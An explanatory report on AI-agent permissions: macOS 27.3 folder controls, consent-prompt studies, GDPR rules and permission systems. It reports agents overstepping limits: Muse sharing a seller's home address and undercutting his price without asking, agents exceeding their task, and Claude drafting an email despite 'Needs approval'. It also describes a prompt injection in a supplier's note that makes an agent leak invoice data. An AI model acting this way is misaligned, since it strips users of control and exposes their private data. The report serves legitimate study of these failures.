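The new controls apply only to new requests. Existing permissions remain valid, according to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access in September without understanding it therefore doesn't have to confirm that choice, though they may notice the new warnings.

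On 5 December 2026, Bonnett (2026) reported in *The Reason Apple Doesn't Want You Handing Your Mac's Full Disk Access* that Apple strongly advises against giving AI agents Full Disk Access. Apple does not appear to have released the final version of macOS 27.3 by that date, so some of this could change.

### The case for Apple's changes and the objections

Gruber gives the best argument for stronger warnings. On an iPhone, a user can agree to everything an app like Muse requests and it still can't read their email or encrypted messages, because Apple offers no permission for that. Many people assume a Mac protects them in the same way. Gruber estimates that about 150 million people use Macs, most of them with little technical knowledge. He had no figures on how many had complained to Apple about agents, and asked Apple's store staff to send him some. Still, even Aten, who writes about technology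 for a living, seems to have been confused by the permission.

Tsai agrees that clearer consent is good, but he thinks warnings don't solve the main problem. People install Muse to find things in their mail or messages, so they need to share some protected data. In October, the only option Apple offered was to share everything, and Apple discouraged people from choosing it. Folder selection in 27.3 partly answers this objection, since a spam filter should now be able to get access to only the mail folder.

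But the app still can't give macOS a list of the folders it needs. The user has to learn which ones from the app's instructions, then find them in System Settings. Apple advises anyone who is unsure to contact the developer.

| Feature | Before macOS 27.3 | macOS 27.3 beta 2 |
|---|---|---|
| User can limit the app to chosen protected folders | No | Yes, by default |
| App can request particular folders | No | No |
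| App can check which access it has | No | No |
| User can allow reading but not changes | No | No |
| User can see which files the app has read | No | Apple has announced no such record |
| App appears in the list before the user adds it | Usually, if it had tried to open a protected folder | Apparently not |

The missing record matters most for disputes like Aten's. Tsai asks how a user would know if an app requested permission to read mail but tampered with backups instead. The menu bar can now show which apps have Full Disk Access, according to Viticci (2026) in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*. That list doesn't show what the apps opened. A dated record of permission changes and of each app's reads could have shown whether Aten turned on Full Disk Access and whether Muse opened the Messages database.

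Even the list of permissions in the Mac's privacy settings may be incomplete. When a user opens a file with an app, macOS can treat that choice as permission and let the app keep its access. Tsai explains in *Privacy & Security Settings Don’t Show Intent-Based Access* that the settings don't show this access.

Some developers think Apple has added too many warnings. Peter Steinberger complained that he had a Mac with no data to protect but couldn't leave an agent unattended on it to build iPhone apps. Early testers objected to the menu bar indicator, and 9to5Mac soon published a command that hides it. Frequent warnings can also teach people to approve them without reading them.

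The criticism about competition is harder for Apple to answer. Siri, Apple's assistant, can read much of the same data without the new confirmations, and it doesn't appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer notes that in macOS 27, Siri and Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, can access an app unless the user excludes it. A user has to grant a rival agent access first. Apple can reasonably reply that its users already trust it with the operating system, so Siri doesn't send their data to an additional company. But that doesn't explain why the defaults should differ, since someone may trust Apple to store their messages and still not want an assistant to read them.

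Heer doesn't think protecting Siri was Apple's motive. He worries more about owners of major platforms using privacy to justify restricting competitors, and would prefer lawmakers to set the rules. Viticci is somewhat sympathetic to the complaint about Siri but considers the new system better for most people. Users who distrust Meta or OpenAI can now limit those companies' agents to a few folders, and experts can still grant them full access with some extra clicks. Gruber, who had feared much tighter restrictions, also concluded that the changes give users more control.

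Viticci and Gruber are probably right that folder selection is an improvement. Someone who wants Muse to sort their tax receipts in a protected folder no longer has to give it access to their messages too.

### What a chosen folder still contains

Choosing a folder reduces the number of files shared, but the agent still gets every kind of content in those files, such as the deleted salary in Osei's job offer or the aunt's voice in a birthday photo.

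The problem is worst with the Messages folder. A user might want an agent to find the time of a dinner in one conversation, but the Mac stores all conversations in the same database, so folder access also gives the agent years of messages from everyone else. Those people never agreed to this. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech made the same point to the Associated Press about agents that read a user's texts. Limiting the agent to one conversation would require the Messages app to offer an interface that returns only the messages the task requires.

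Apple does distinguish between kinds of content in one place. According to Tsai's summary, the confirmations for System & App Protection Override include a line about viewing hidden and recently deleted photos. Users learn from it that an app may see these photos, but they see it when deciding whether to let the app bypass protections altogether. They can't use the confirmation to share the rest of their photo library while withholding those photos.

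### The seller's home address

Another incident with Muse involved information that the agent was allowed to read. In late September, Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, a stranger came to his house late at night to collect it. Grantham-Philips reports that Muse had accepted the buyer's offer and given him Robb's home address without telling Robb. When the buyer arrived, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account.

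Robb traced the disclosure to the "always allow" permissions he had granted when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had expected the agent to check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address. Muse also suggested to the buyer of another item that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that error.

Meta had designed Muse to prevent surprises like this. Before the launch, the company told Axios that a component called Sentinel would decide whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), users could limit a permission to one task, transaction or period of time, and Muse would ask before more sensitive actions. It could carry out lower-risk tasks without asking if the user had already authorised them. Robb's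 "always allow" setting seems to have counted as authorisation for the whole sale, including the address.

In Aten's case, the main question is whether Muse should have had access to the messages. In Robb's case, Muse had been given access to his address and needed it to arrange a pickup, but it failed by disclosing the address to a stranger before Robb had agreed to the sale or knew that anyone was coming. A useful permission would have let Muse read the address and negotiate, but required Robb's approval before it sent the address to a particular buyer.

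Apple's new folder controls couldn't have prevented this, because Muse got the address from Robb's Marketplace profile, not from a protected folder on a Mac.

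## Experiments on asking for consent and predicting it

Robb chose "always allow" without expecting Muse to give a stranger his address, and Aten may have turned on Full Disk Access without understanding it. Experiments on phones suggest that such mistakes are common. Many people approve prompts without reading them, and those who read them often misjudge what they are allowing. Researchers have since tried to predict users' choices so that agents can ask less often. But most of these experiments told participants which data was involved, so they provide little evidence about content that users don't know is in a file.

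### Prompts at installation

Early versions of Android asked for permissions only when a user installed an app. A page listed every permission the app requested, and the user could accept all of them or cancel. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) tested whether this page informed users. In autumn 2011 they surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others use their own phones in a coffee shop.

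The researchers didn't tell the 25 participants that the study was about security. They asked each person to install a coupon app, then asked what had been on the previous page. Of the 24 participants whose results they counted, four had looked at the permissions, ten knew the page listed them but hadn't looked, and ten had never noticed them. In the survey, a very similar share of respondents (17.5%) said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

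Few people understood the permissions. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents correctly answered all three of their multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allow. The scoring was strict, because an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones. But when the 25 people in the coffee shop explained the permissions of an app they already used, they averaged just 39% correct. Only nine of them correctly said whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge.

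One survey question was about the camera permission, which let an app take new pictures. Only about 22% of the people who got this question selected "see pictures taken by other applications". Felt and colleagues later discovered that any Android app could view or edit the existing photo library without permission. Most users had evidently not noticed that apps could access stored photos, and at first the researchers hadn't either.

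Three of the ten people who knew about the permissions page said they used to read it but had stopped. This may be habituation, the tendency to pay less attention to a prompt the more often it appears. About 90% of apps showed permission warnings at the time.

### Prompts during use

Google changed the system in Android 6.0 so that apps built for the new version request permissions while running (Lake, 2015, *Building better apps with Runtime Permissions*). Someone who has just tapped "find the nearest stop" can then see why the app is requesting their location. According to Android's documentation, the system still grants "normal" permissions, such as setting the wallpaper, at installation without a prompt.

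In the same month, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) published evidence in *Android Permissions Remystified* on how many prompts this approach might require. They gave 36 people modified phones to use as their main device for a week. The phones logged 27 million requests for protected resources, about 75% of them from apps that gave no visible sign of running. Many requests were harmless, such as checking whether the phone was online, but apps also obtained sensitive data, mostly location, about 5,100 times per person per day, or once every 17 seconds.

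The phones took occasional screenshots when an app used one of 12 sensitive permissions. At the end of the week, participants guessed from these screenshots what the app had been accessing. The researchers then told them the answer and asked if they would have blocked it. Participants said they would have blocked 149 of 423 requests (35%), most often because the data seemed irrelevant to what the app did. Thirty of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one request. The real refusal rate might be lower, since nobody in the survey lost a useful feature by refusing.

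Phones can't ask every 17 seconds, so they generally ask the first time an app wants a kind of data and remember the answer. Wijesekera and colleagues checked how well a first answer predicts later ones. When they asked the same person twice about the same app and permission, the answers matched only 51.3% of the time, no better than chance. When the app's visibility was also the same both times, the answers matched 83.5% of the time. Asking once for each combination of app, permission and visibility would have meant about 34 prompts per person in the first week.

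### Why agents strain both kinds of prompt

Asking for consent at installation requires a list of the data the software will use, and nobody can write that list in advance for an agent.

Prompts during use allow for this, but they work only if there are few enough for a person to consider each one. A phone app might ask for location and contacts, but an agent booking a flight might need a name, date of birth, passport number, calendar and bank card. An agent making a family album might use the dates, places, faces and sound in thousands of photos. Photo pickers don't solve this problem, because the user selects the photos before the agent has decided what to read in them.

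Users could instead set rules in advance. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another had a model review actions automatically. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

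The group with rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that judged every action and 14.5 points less than automatic review. Participants with rules had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most of the decisions themselves. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. The three systems differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why people with rules approved more.

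### Predicting a user's choices

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, proposed that software should learn a user's preferences and make many of these decisions itself. They asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant. In invented scenarios on topics such as health, travel and finance, participants decided whether the assistant could share particular data with a particular tool, such as their social security number with a tax service. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

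A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need. The researchers warned participants that this could happen. Participants still agreed to share the unnecessary data about 78% of the time when they had mistaken it for necessary data, and 38% of the time when they had recognised it as unnecessary. They were more careful with some kinds of data, such as a child's name, which they withheld in 65% of cases.

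The predictor has two parts. One is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives the user's past decisions and a short description of the user, including their age group, education and attitude to privacy. The other uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many shopping and film recommendations, to learn from people who made similar choices. It represents each user *u* and each request *i* as a list of numbers, which it adjusts to fit the known decisions. It then multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results:

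`score(u, i) = e_u · e_i`

A score above a set threshold counts as a prediction that the user would share the data. The researchers add the most confident of these predictions to the language model's prompt as examples, and the model makes the final prediction and gives it a confidence score.

To test the predictor, Wu and colleagues divided each person's questions into five groups and predicted the answers in each group from the other four. The table compares the results with those of a hypothetical program that always shares:

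| Method | Accuracy | Data the user refused to share, wrongly shared | Data the user agreed to share, wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always share | 69.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Predictor without the user's past decisions | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| With decisions from 1–4 scenarios | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| With all available past decisions | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

Without a user's history, the predictor was less accurate than the program that always shares, which was right in the 5,244 of 7,563 test decisions where participants had agreed to share. The predictor is still a better privacy tool, since it would have withheld most of the data that people wanted to keep private.

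The researchers also report 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of the decisions. Users would have to make the other 74.1% themselves or accept predictions that are about 82% accurate.

The test was also easier than real use would be, because it included only the answers "always share" and "never share" and left out every case in which a participant wanted the assistant to ask again. On average, the omitted cases made up more than half of the answers, and they probably include many of the decisions that people found hardest. Yan's participants chose "ask" even more often.

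### Ten decisions in one task

Even fairly accurate predictions can add up to frequent mistakes when a task requires many of them. If ten decisions were independent, the chance of getting all ten right would be:

`at 85.1% accuracy: 0.851^10 ≈ 20%`

`at 94.4% accuracy: 0.944^10 ≈ 56%`

The second figure also overstates how much work the predictor would save. Ten high-confidence predictions would come from about 39 requests, and the user would have to decide the other 29.

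Assuming independent errors is only an illustration, because errors tend to cluster by user. The predictor made no mistakes for 12.7% of users. The test included an average of 42 decisions per user, and if errors were independent, the chance of getting all 42 right would be about 0.1%. For the fifth of users with the least accurate predictions, average accuracy was only 69.7%. A person with consistent preferences could therefore expect much better than a 20% chance of ten correct decisions, while others would have a lower chance.

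Overall accuracy also treats wrongful sharing and wrongful refusal as equally bad. Suppose a user would allow seven of the ten requests and refuse three, which is close to the proportion in the data. With the error rates in the last row of the table, and again assuming independence, the chance of at least one mistake of each kind would be:

`wrongful sharing: 1 − 0.848^3 ≈ 39%`

`wrongful refusal: 1 − 0.852^7 ≈ 67%`

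Wrongly sharing data is usually worse than wrongly withholding it, because the user can't undo the sharing. Wrongly withholding it may cause a failed booking or an extra question. A system could require more confidence before it shares data than before it withholds it, but it would then prompt the user more often. It would also need a separate way to enforce its decisions, which Wu and colleagues leave to other research.

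"Wrongful" here means only that the prediction differed from what the participant chose. Participants often agreed to share data that the task didn't need, so a perfect predictor would share it too.

### Permission and intention

Repeated approval may also be a poor sign of what people want. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, a third said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests.

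Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. Wu and colleagues trained their predictor on answers from an 18-minute study in which people were concentrating on privacy. In everyday use, the predictor would also learn from people who click "allow" because they are tired or in a hurry.

The practitioners distinguished what an agent may do from what they had asked it to do. One gave an agent access to an entire workspace but asked it to change a single project, and it changed other projects as well. Another gave an agent full permission, and it sometimes created files nobody had requested. These are cases of scope creep because the agents did more than they were asked, without necessarily exceeding their permissions. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems treat the task and the permitted access as separate limits.

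A refusal can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether this complied with the refusals. Someone who tells an agent not to open a file of passwords may mean only that file, or may mean that the agent shouldn't do anything that requires a password.

Two of the survey results conflict when a file has hidden contents. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other kinds, but 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Both preferences are reasonable if people know what is in the file. A read-only request for a workbook like the one the Northern Ireland police published would fit the first preference but could violate the second.

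These are self-reports from people the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media. Most users know less about software than these respondents do, and are probably less likely to suspect that a file has hidden content.

### Data that the prompt doesn't name

Felt and colleagues tested whether people understood categories of permission, not whether they knew what a particular file contained. Wijesekera and colleagues came closer to testing the latter by telling participants about access that many hadn't noticed. Participants had correctly guessed what the app was accessing for only 24% of the requests they later wanted to block, so many of these refusals depended on information they would not otherwise have had. But that information described general kinds of data, such as location or text messages, not the contents of a photo or document.

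Wu and colleagues named every type of data in their scenarios, which may have affected the answers. In the travel scenarios, participants chose "always share" for only 17.8% of requests in which the assistant used a cloud drive to get documents such as passport scans, compared with 36% for travel as a whole. Participants might have been less cautious if the request had mentioned only "a file from your drive", but the researchers didn't test this.

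The closest test is in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the request doesn't show that the file contains the raw rows.

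Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four types of prompt:

| What the prompt included | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
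| The same information, linked to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, though people also took longer and refused slightly more legitimate requests. The advantage of linking the evidence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences such as task type, Hossain and colleagues estimated that linking reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range included no reduction.

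The result doesn't transfer directly to embedded content. For a third of the unsafe requests, the violation was visible in the request itself, and the two simpler prompts also left out the user's original instruction. Anyone who opened `report.csv` would see the invoice rows, but someone who opens a Live Photo may never notice its sound. The agent had also built the CSV file itself, so software could record where the rows came from, whereas software would have to inspect a photo that arrives from a phone.

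Past choices are weak evidence of whether a person would share embedded content, because the person may not have known it was there. Suppose the parent has let an agent read forty photos to write captions. A predictor that records each decision as "photo: allow" could predict with high confidence that the parent would share the next photo. But if the parent didn't know that the photos included sound, the forty approvals are no evidence that the parent would share the aunt's voice. Collaborative filtering wouldn't solve this, since other parents may also have approved their photos without knowing about the sound.

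Wu and colleagues used a language model partly because it can make predictions about kinds of data that are missing from the user's history. Such a model might correctly predict that this parent would withhold a recording of a relative discussing a hospital appointment. However, software would first have to find the recording and list it separately from the picture. The agent could then also ask the parent about it. The answer would be real evidence of the parent's preference, but it might not apply to a different task.

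## Consent and purpose in European data-protection law

Under European law, a tap on "allow" counts as consent only if the person knows what they are agreeing to. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) applies to almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, including storing it.

Suppose the parent gives an agent the original birthday photo and asks it to improve the lighting. The provider's system does so, but it also extracts the coordinates and the sound, in which the aunt mentions her hospital appointment. No court appears to have ruled on such a case, but the general rules settle much of it.

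### Consent and other legal bases

The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". According to its preamble, the person must know at least who is responsible for the data and what it is for. By uploading the photo, the parent clearly agreed to have the picture edited, but not to have its location read, because nobody told them this would happen. A button marked "Allow access to this photo" wouldn't help the provider much, since a company that uses data for several purposes needs consent for each.

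The parent can't consent for the aunt either. Consent covers only data about the person who gives it, although parents can usually decide for their own young children.

Companies don't always need consent, because the GDPR has five other legal bases. Two of them are plausible here. One lets a company use a customer's data when this is necessary to perform their contract. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that the use must be "objectively indispensable" to what the contract provides. Editing the picture meets that test, but reading the coordinates doesn't. This basis doesn't cover the aunt's data, because she has no contract with the provider.

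The other basis is legitimate interests. A company can use data without consent if it needs the data for a legitimate interest and the person's rights don't outweigh it. This probably covers the aunt's face, because no software can brighten a group photo without processing everyone in it, but it doesn't cover her voice, which the provider doesn't need.

An agent that reads the file on the parent's phone or computer must also comply with the ePrivacy Directive, the law behind cookie banners. The directive requires consent to access information on someone's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service they explicitly requested.

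### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Under European Union law, companies must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not use it in ways incompatible with them. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, adds that a company should determine these purposes when it collects the data. Following this guidance is awkward for an agent that decides what to read as it works.

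A company judging whether a new purpose is compatible with the old one must consider the link between them, the setting in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences and any safeguards. A provider could argue that a photo's time and place help its software calculate the angle of the sun, which might be reasonable for a beach photo but not for one of an indoor party. Adding the coordinates to an advertising profile would fail the compatibility test in both cases.

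The *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* now specifies that purpose limitation covers data collected "whether from the data subject or otherwise". That includes the aunt's voice, which reached the provider through someone else.

Data minimisation limits a company to the data it needs for its purpose. Improving a photo's lighting requires its pixels, and perhaps the exposure settings and depth data, but not the coordinates or the sound. Unlike most file permissions, the law distinguishes between kinds of content by task. The rule applies even when a company has valid consent, so Shutterfly's argument that users had given it access to their photos would not by itself satisfy it.

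The rule is weaker if a company can define its purpose broadly. For example, an app could claim that it needs everything in the file to "improve the service". European regulators said in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague, but someone still has to notice such wording and complain.

### Protection by design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build these principles into their systems. By default, a system may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose. Companies can take cost into account, but removing coordinates and a sound track takes only a few lines of code. The provider could do this before the agent opens the file, and could also stop the agent from saving or reporting a location inferred from the picture.

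The duty in Article 25 falls on whoever is responsible for using the data. The preamble only encourages product makers to follow the same approach, so the article doesn't clearly oblige Apple to make its photo picker remove coordinates when another company's app receives the photo.

### Personal use and responsibility

The GDPR doesn't apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity", so the parent can edit family photos without complying with it. The company that supplies the tool isn't exempt. The parent could lose the exemption by publishing the photos. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice refused the exemption to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public website. She had mentioned one colleague's foot injury, which the Court treated as health data.

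A controller decides why and how data is used, while a processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The provider is probably the controller for extracting the location and the sound, since the parent requested neither. A company that starts as a processor becomes a controller if it decides to use the data for its own purposes.

Responsibility is less clear when the model reads the coordinates partway through a task without being instructed to. Software can't be a controller, but the app's developer, the model's supplier and an outside search service may each have influenced what happened. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the law assigns duties to particular roles, which don't correspond neatly to an agent's whole chain of suppliers. The company held responsible for an error may not have the logs needed to explain it.

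### Sensitive facts that data reveals indirectly

The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion, ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. A company can't rely on a contract or its legitimate interests alone to use such data. It also needs one of a short list of exceptions, such as explicit consent. The aunt's remark about her hospital appointment is health data, so the provider has no realistic legal basis for transcribing it.

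In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20), the CJEU extended this protection to facts that someone can deduce. Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, including their partner's name, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A partner's name isn't sensitive by itself, but together with the declarant's name it can reveal sexual orientation.

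In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the GDPR's protection of sensitive data covers data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information", a phrase quoted in Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"*. The GDPR refers to data "revealing" religion or ethnic origin but "concerning" health or sexual orientation. Wiggin explains that the Court refused to read "concerning" as requiring a more direct connection, because that would protect some sensitive facts less than others.

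The location of a mosque or a cancer clinic could therefore count as sensitive data, whether it comes from a photo's coordinates or is inferred from the view. In *Meta Platforms*, the Court added that information can count as sensitive even if it is incorrect or the company wasn't trying to obtain it, so an agent's wrong guess about someone's religion could also break the law. The Court also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the restrictions apply to the whole set. Even after software separates the coordinates and sound from a photo, it can't separate a face from the ethnic origin that face may suggest.

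One objection to treating photos as sensitive data whenever they suggest something about a person's religion or health is that almost any photo would qualify. A headscarf may indicate religion, and glasses indicate poor eyesight. A photo-editing service could not practically operate if it needed explicit consent from everyone in every such picture.

The GDPR's preamble partly answers this by stating that photographs are not automatically sensitive data. They count as biometric data only when software processes them to identify someone. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on video that footage of a person in a wheelchair isn't sensitive in itself but becomes sensitive if a company analyses it to deduce facts about health. By the same reasoning, an agent could brighten a picture of the aunt in her glasses but would be restricted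 from recording that she has poor eyesight.

That line is sensible but hard to reconcile with the Court's view that a company's aim doesn't matter. Later rulings have not narrowed the rule. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the Court treated online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. In *Russmedia* (2025), it required an online marketplace to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and to check that the advertiser was the person described or had that person's explicit consent. If courts applied this to private photo editing, providers would have to examine every picture for sensitive facts, which is the kind of inference the law is meant to restrict.

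### What regulators have said about agents

The ICO published its first report on agentic AI in January 2026. It warned that companies may define an agent's purposes too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks, and that agents may process more data than they need or infer sensitive data unintentionally. It cited an agent connected to databases it doesn't need as an example of poor design. Companies remain responsible for what their agents do. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is not formal guidance. The ICO has not yet explained how it would apply these principles to a particular file.

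Spain's regulator, the AEPD, was more specific about hidden data. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) lists a failure to filter "unstructured information and metadata" among the threats that arise from authorised processing. So a company can have permission to use a document and still put people at risk by passing all of it to an agent. The AEPD proposes measures that include filtering data streams and cataloguing unstructured sources, and warns companies against shifting all responsibility to the user. But the guide is for organisations and excludes domestic use of agents, so it doesn't directly address a parent who uses one on a family photo.

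### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. A leaked draft would have limited most of the extra protection to data that directly reveals a sensitive fact, largely reversing the C-184/20 ruling. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

The published proposal would instead add an exception for sensitive data in developing and operating AI. Under the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025), a company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and remove any it found. If removal required disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs. The exception could protect a provider whose agent came across the aunt's remark by accident, but probably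 not one that transcribed every sound track by design.

On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on their position, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they kept the GDPR's definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that they also kept the AI exception for sensitive data but added safeguards.

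The most disputed provision concerns legitimate interests. The campaign group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the member states' text would make almost any use of personal data "in the context of AI" automatically lawful. Under the Commission's narrower original version, a person's rights could still outweigh the company's interest. If noyb is right about the new text, a provider could more easily justify extracting a photo's location without consent, though it would still have to show that it needed the location.

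None of this is law yet. The European Parliament has to agree on its own position before it can negotiate with the member states. In early December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament's work had paused because its largest political group was divided.

### Apple's rule on third-party AI

Since November 2025, Apple's own App Store guideline 5.1.2(i) has required apps to disclose when they share personal data with third-party AI and to get explicit permission first. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* says it is unclear how Apple will enforce this.

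The rule helps users who don't realise that a photo app sends their pictures to another company. But an app could probably comply with a message such as "We send your photo to OpenAI to improve the lighting", which doesn't mention coordinates or sound. The rule applies only to third parties, so Meta doesn't need this permission to send data from its own app to its own AI.

European law has a similar gap, because the details a company must give depend on where it got the data:

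| What the company must disclose | Apple's third-party AI rule | GDPR, to the person who supplied the data | GDPR, to other people the data describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the data | Yes | Yes, at least by category | Yes, at least by category |
| What the data is for | In general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Kinds of data | Not expressly | No | Yes |

The GDPR seems to assume that people know what data they have supplied, which is reasonable when they fill in a form but not when they share a photo with hidden sound. If that sound includes the voice of the user's aunt, she has a right to be told that the provider holds a recording of her. However, the provider may not know who she is, and it can claim an exemption if informing her would take disproportionate effort.

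The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent close part of the gap by requiring companies that rely on consent to state the type of data. A provider that relies on its contract with the parent doesn't have to list the coordinates or the sound in advance. The parent can find out afterwards by requesting a copy of their data, but would first have to suspect that the provider had this information.

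## How current agents and research systems enforce permissions

European law limits a company to the personal data a task needs, but an agent will keep to that limit only if its software checks what it reads and sends. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 research systems that let users set limits for an agent, and tested five commercial agents. Most of the research systems try to stop unauthorised actions in general, and only three focus on preventing leaks of private data.

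### From a user's choice to an enforced rule

Michael and Roesner divide a permission system's work into three stages. The user states a policy, the system derives an internal rule from it, and some mechanism enforces the rule when the agent acts.

Users can often choose a policy from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never". Some systems instead let them write one in plain language, and AgentSpec lets them write one as a program.

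The derivation stage turns this into a form a computer can apply. In Sharma and Grossman's *AC4A* (2026), a user can write that an agent may see their calendar for July. A language model translates the sentence into a formal permission, which the user can correct before it takes effect. Other systems predict a policy instead of asking for one, either from the context or, like Wu and colleagues' predictor, from past choices.

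A system called Progent enforces permission rules with ordinary code that checks each action against them. Other systems ask a second AI model or the user to judge the action.

Twelve of the 21 systems reduce the effort of setting permissions, eleven give their rules a formal basis, and twelve enforce them without leaving the decision to an AI model. Michael and Roesner conclude that no system fully combines all three, although their own lists include a system called FORGE in every category. FORGE uses a model to translate the user's plain-language policy into formal rules, which ordinary code then enforces. It isn't a complete solution either, because if the model mistranslates the policy, the code will enforce the wrong rule.

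Only six of the systems clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. All except GAAP rely on the agent's provider being trustworthy, so they offer no protection if a photo reaches the provider with its sound attached.

### Five commercial agents

Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. They gave the chatbots access to a test Gmail account and the desktop agents access to a folder.

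| Agent | How the user sets limits | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (chatbot) | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each kind of action | Claude sometimes acted without asking under "Needs approval" |
| Claude Cowork (desktop) | Approves access to a folder | The user couldn't revoke the access in the app |
| ChatGPT (chat mode) | Approves each action | The user couldn't approve actions in advance |
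| ChatGPT (agent mode, with a remote browser) | No settings | ChatGPT used Gmail without asking |
| Codex (desktop) | Approves actions, or turns on review by a model | Model review applied to every tool in the session |

The most surprising result came from the Claude chatbot, which created an email draft without asking even though "Needs approval" was selected. The browser's log marked the action `approvalRequired: false`. When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced the behavior at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic on 2 July. Users could prevent it only by blocking the action or disconnecting the service.

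New Cowork sessions start without earlier permissions, but an old session keeps its folder access if the user reopens it. The only permanent remedies the researchers found were uninstalling the app and, where available, using the operating system's own controls.

Like the folder selection in macOS 27.3, none of the settings they describe can divide a file.

### Approval by a model

Since these tests, Anthropic has made approval by a model the default for its coding agent on most individual and team plans, starting 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). In auto mode, a separate classifier model checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval.

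On 22 October Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week. Users will now at least know that a model may approve actions for them. The announcement doesn't mention the "Needs approval" setting or the email drafts. None of the works cited here reports a later change to ChatGPT's permissions.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people review permission prompts poorly. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

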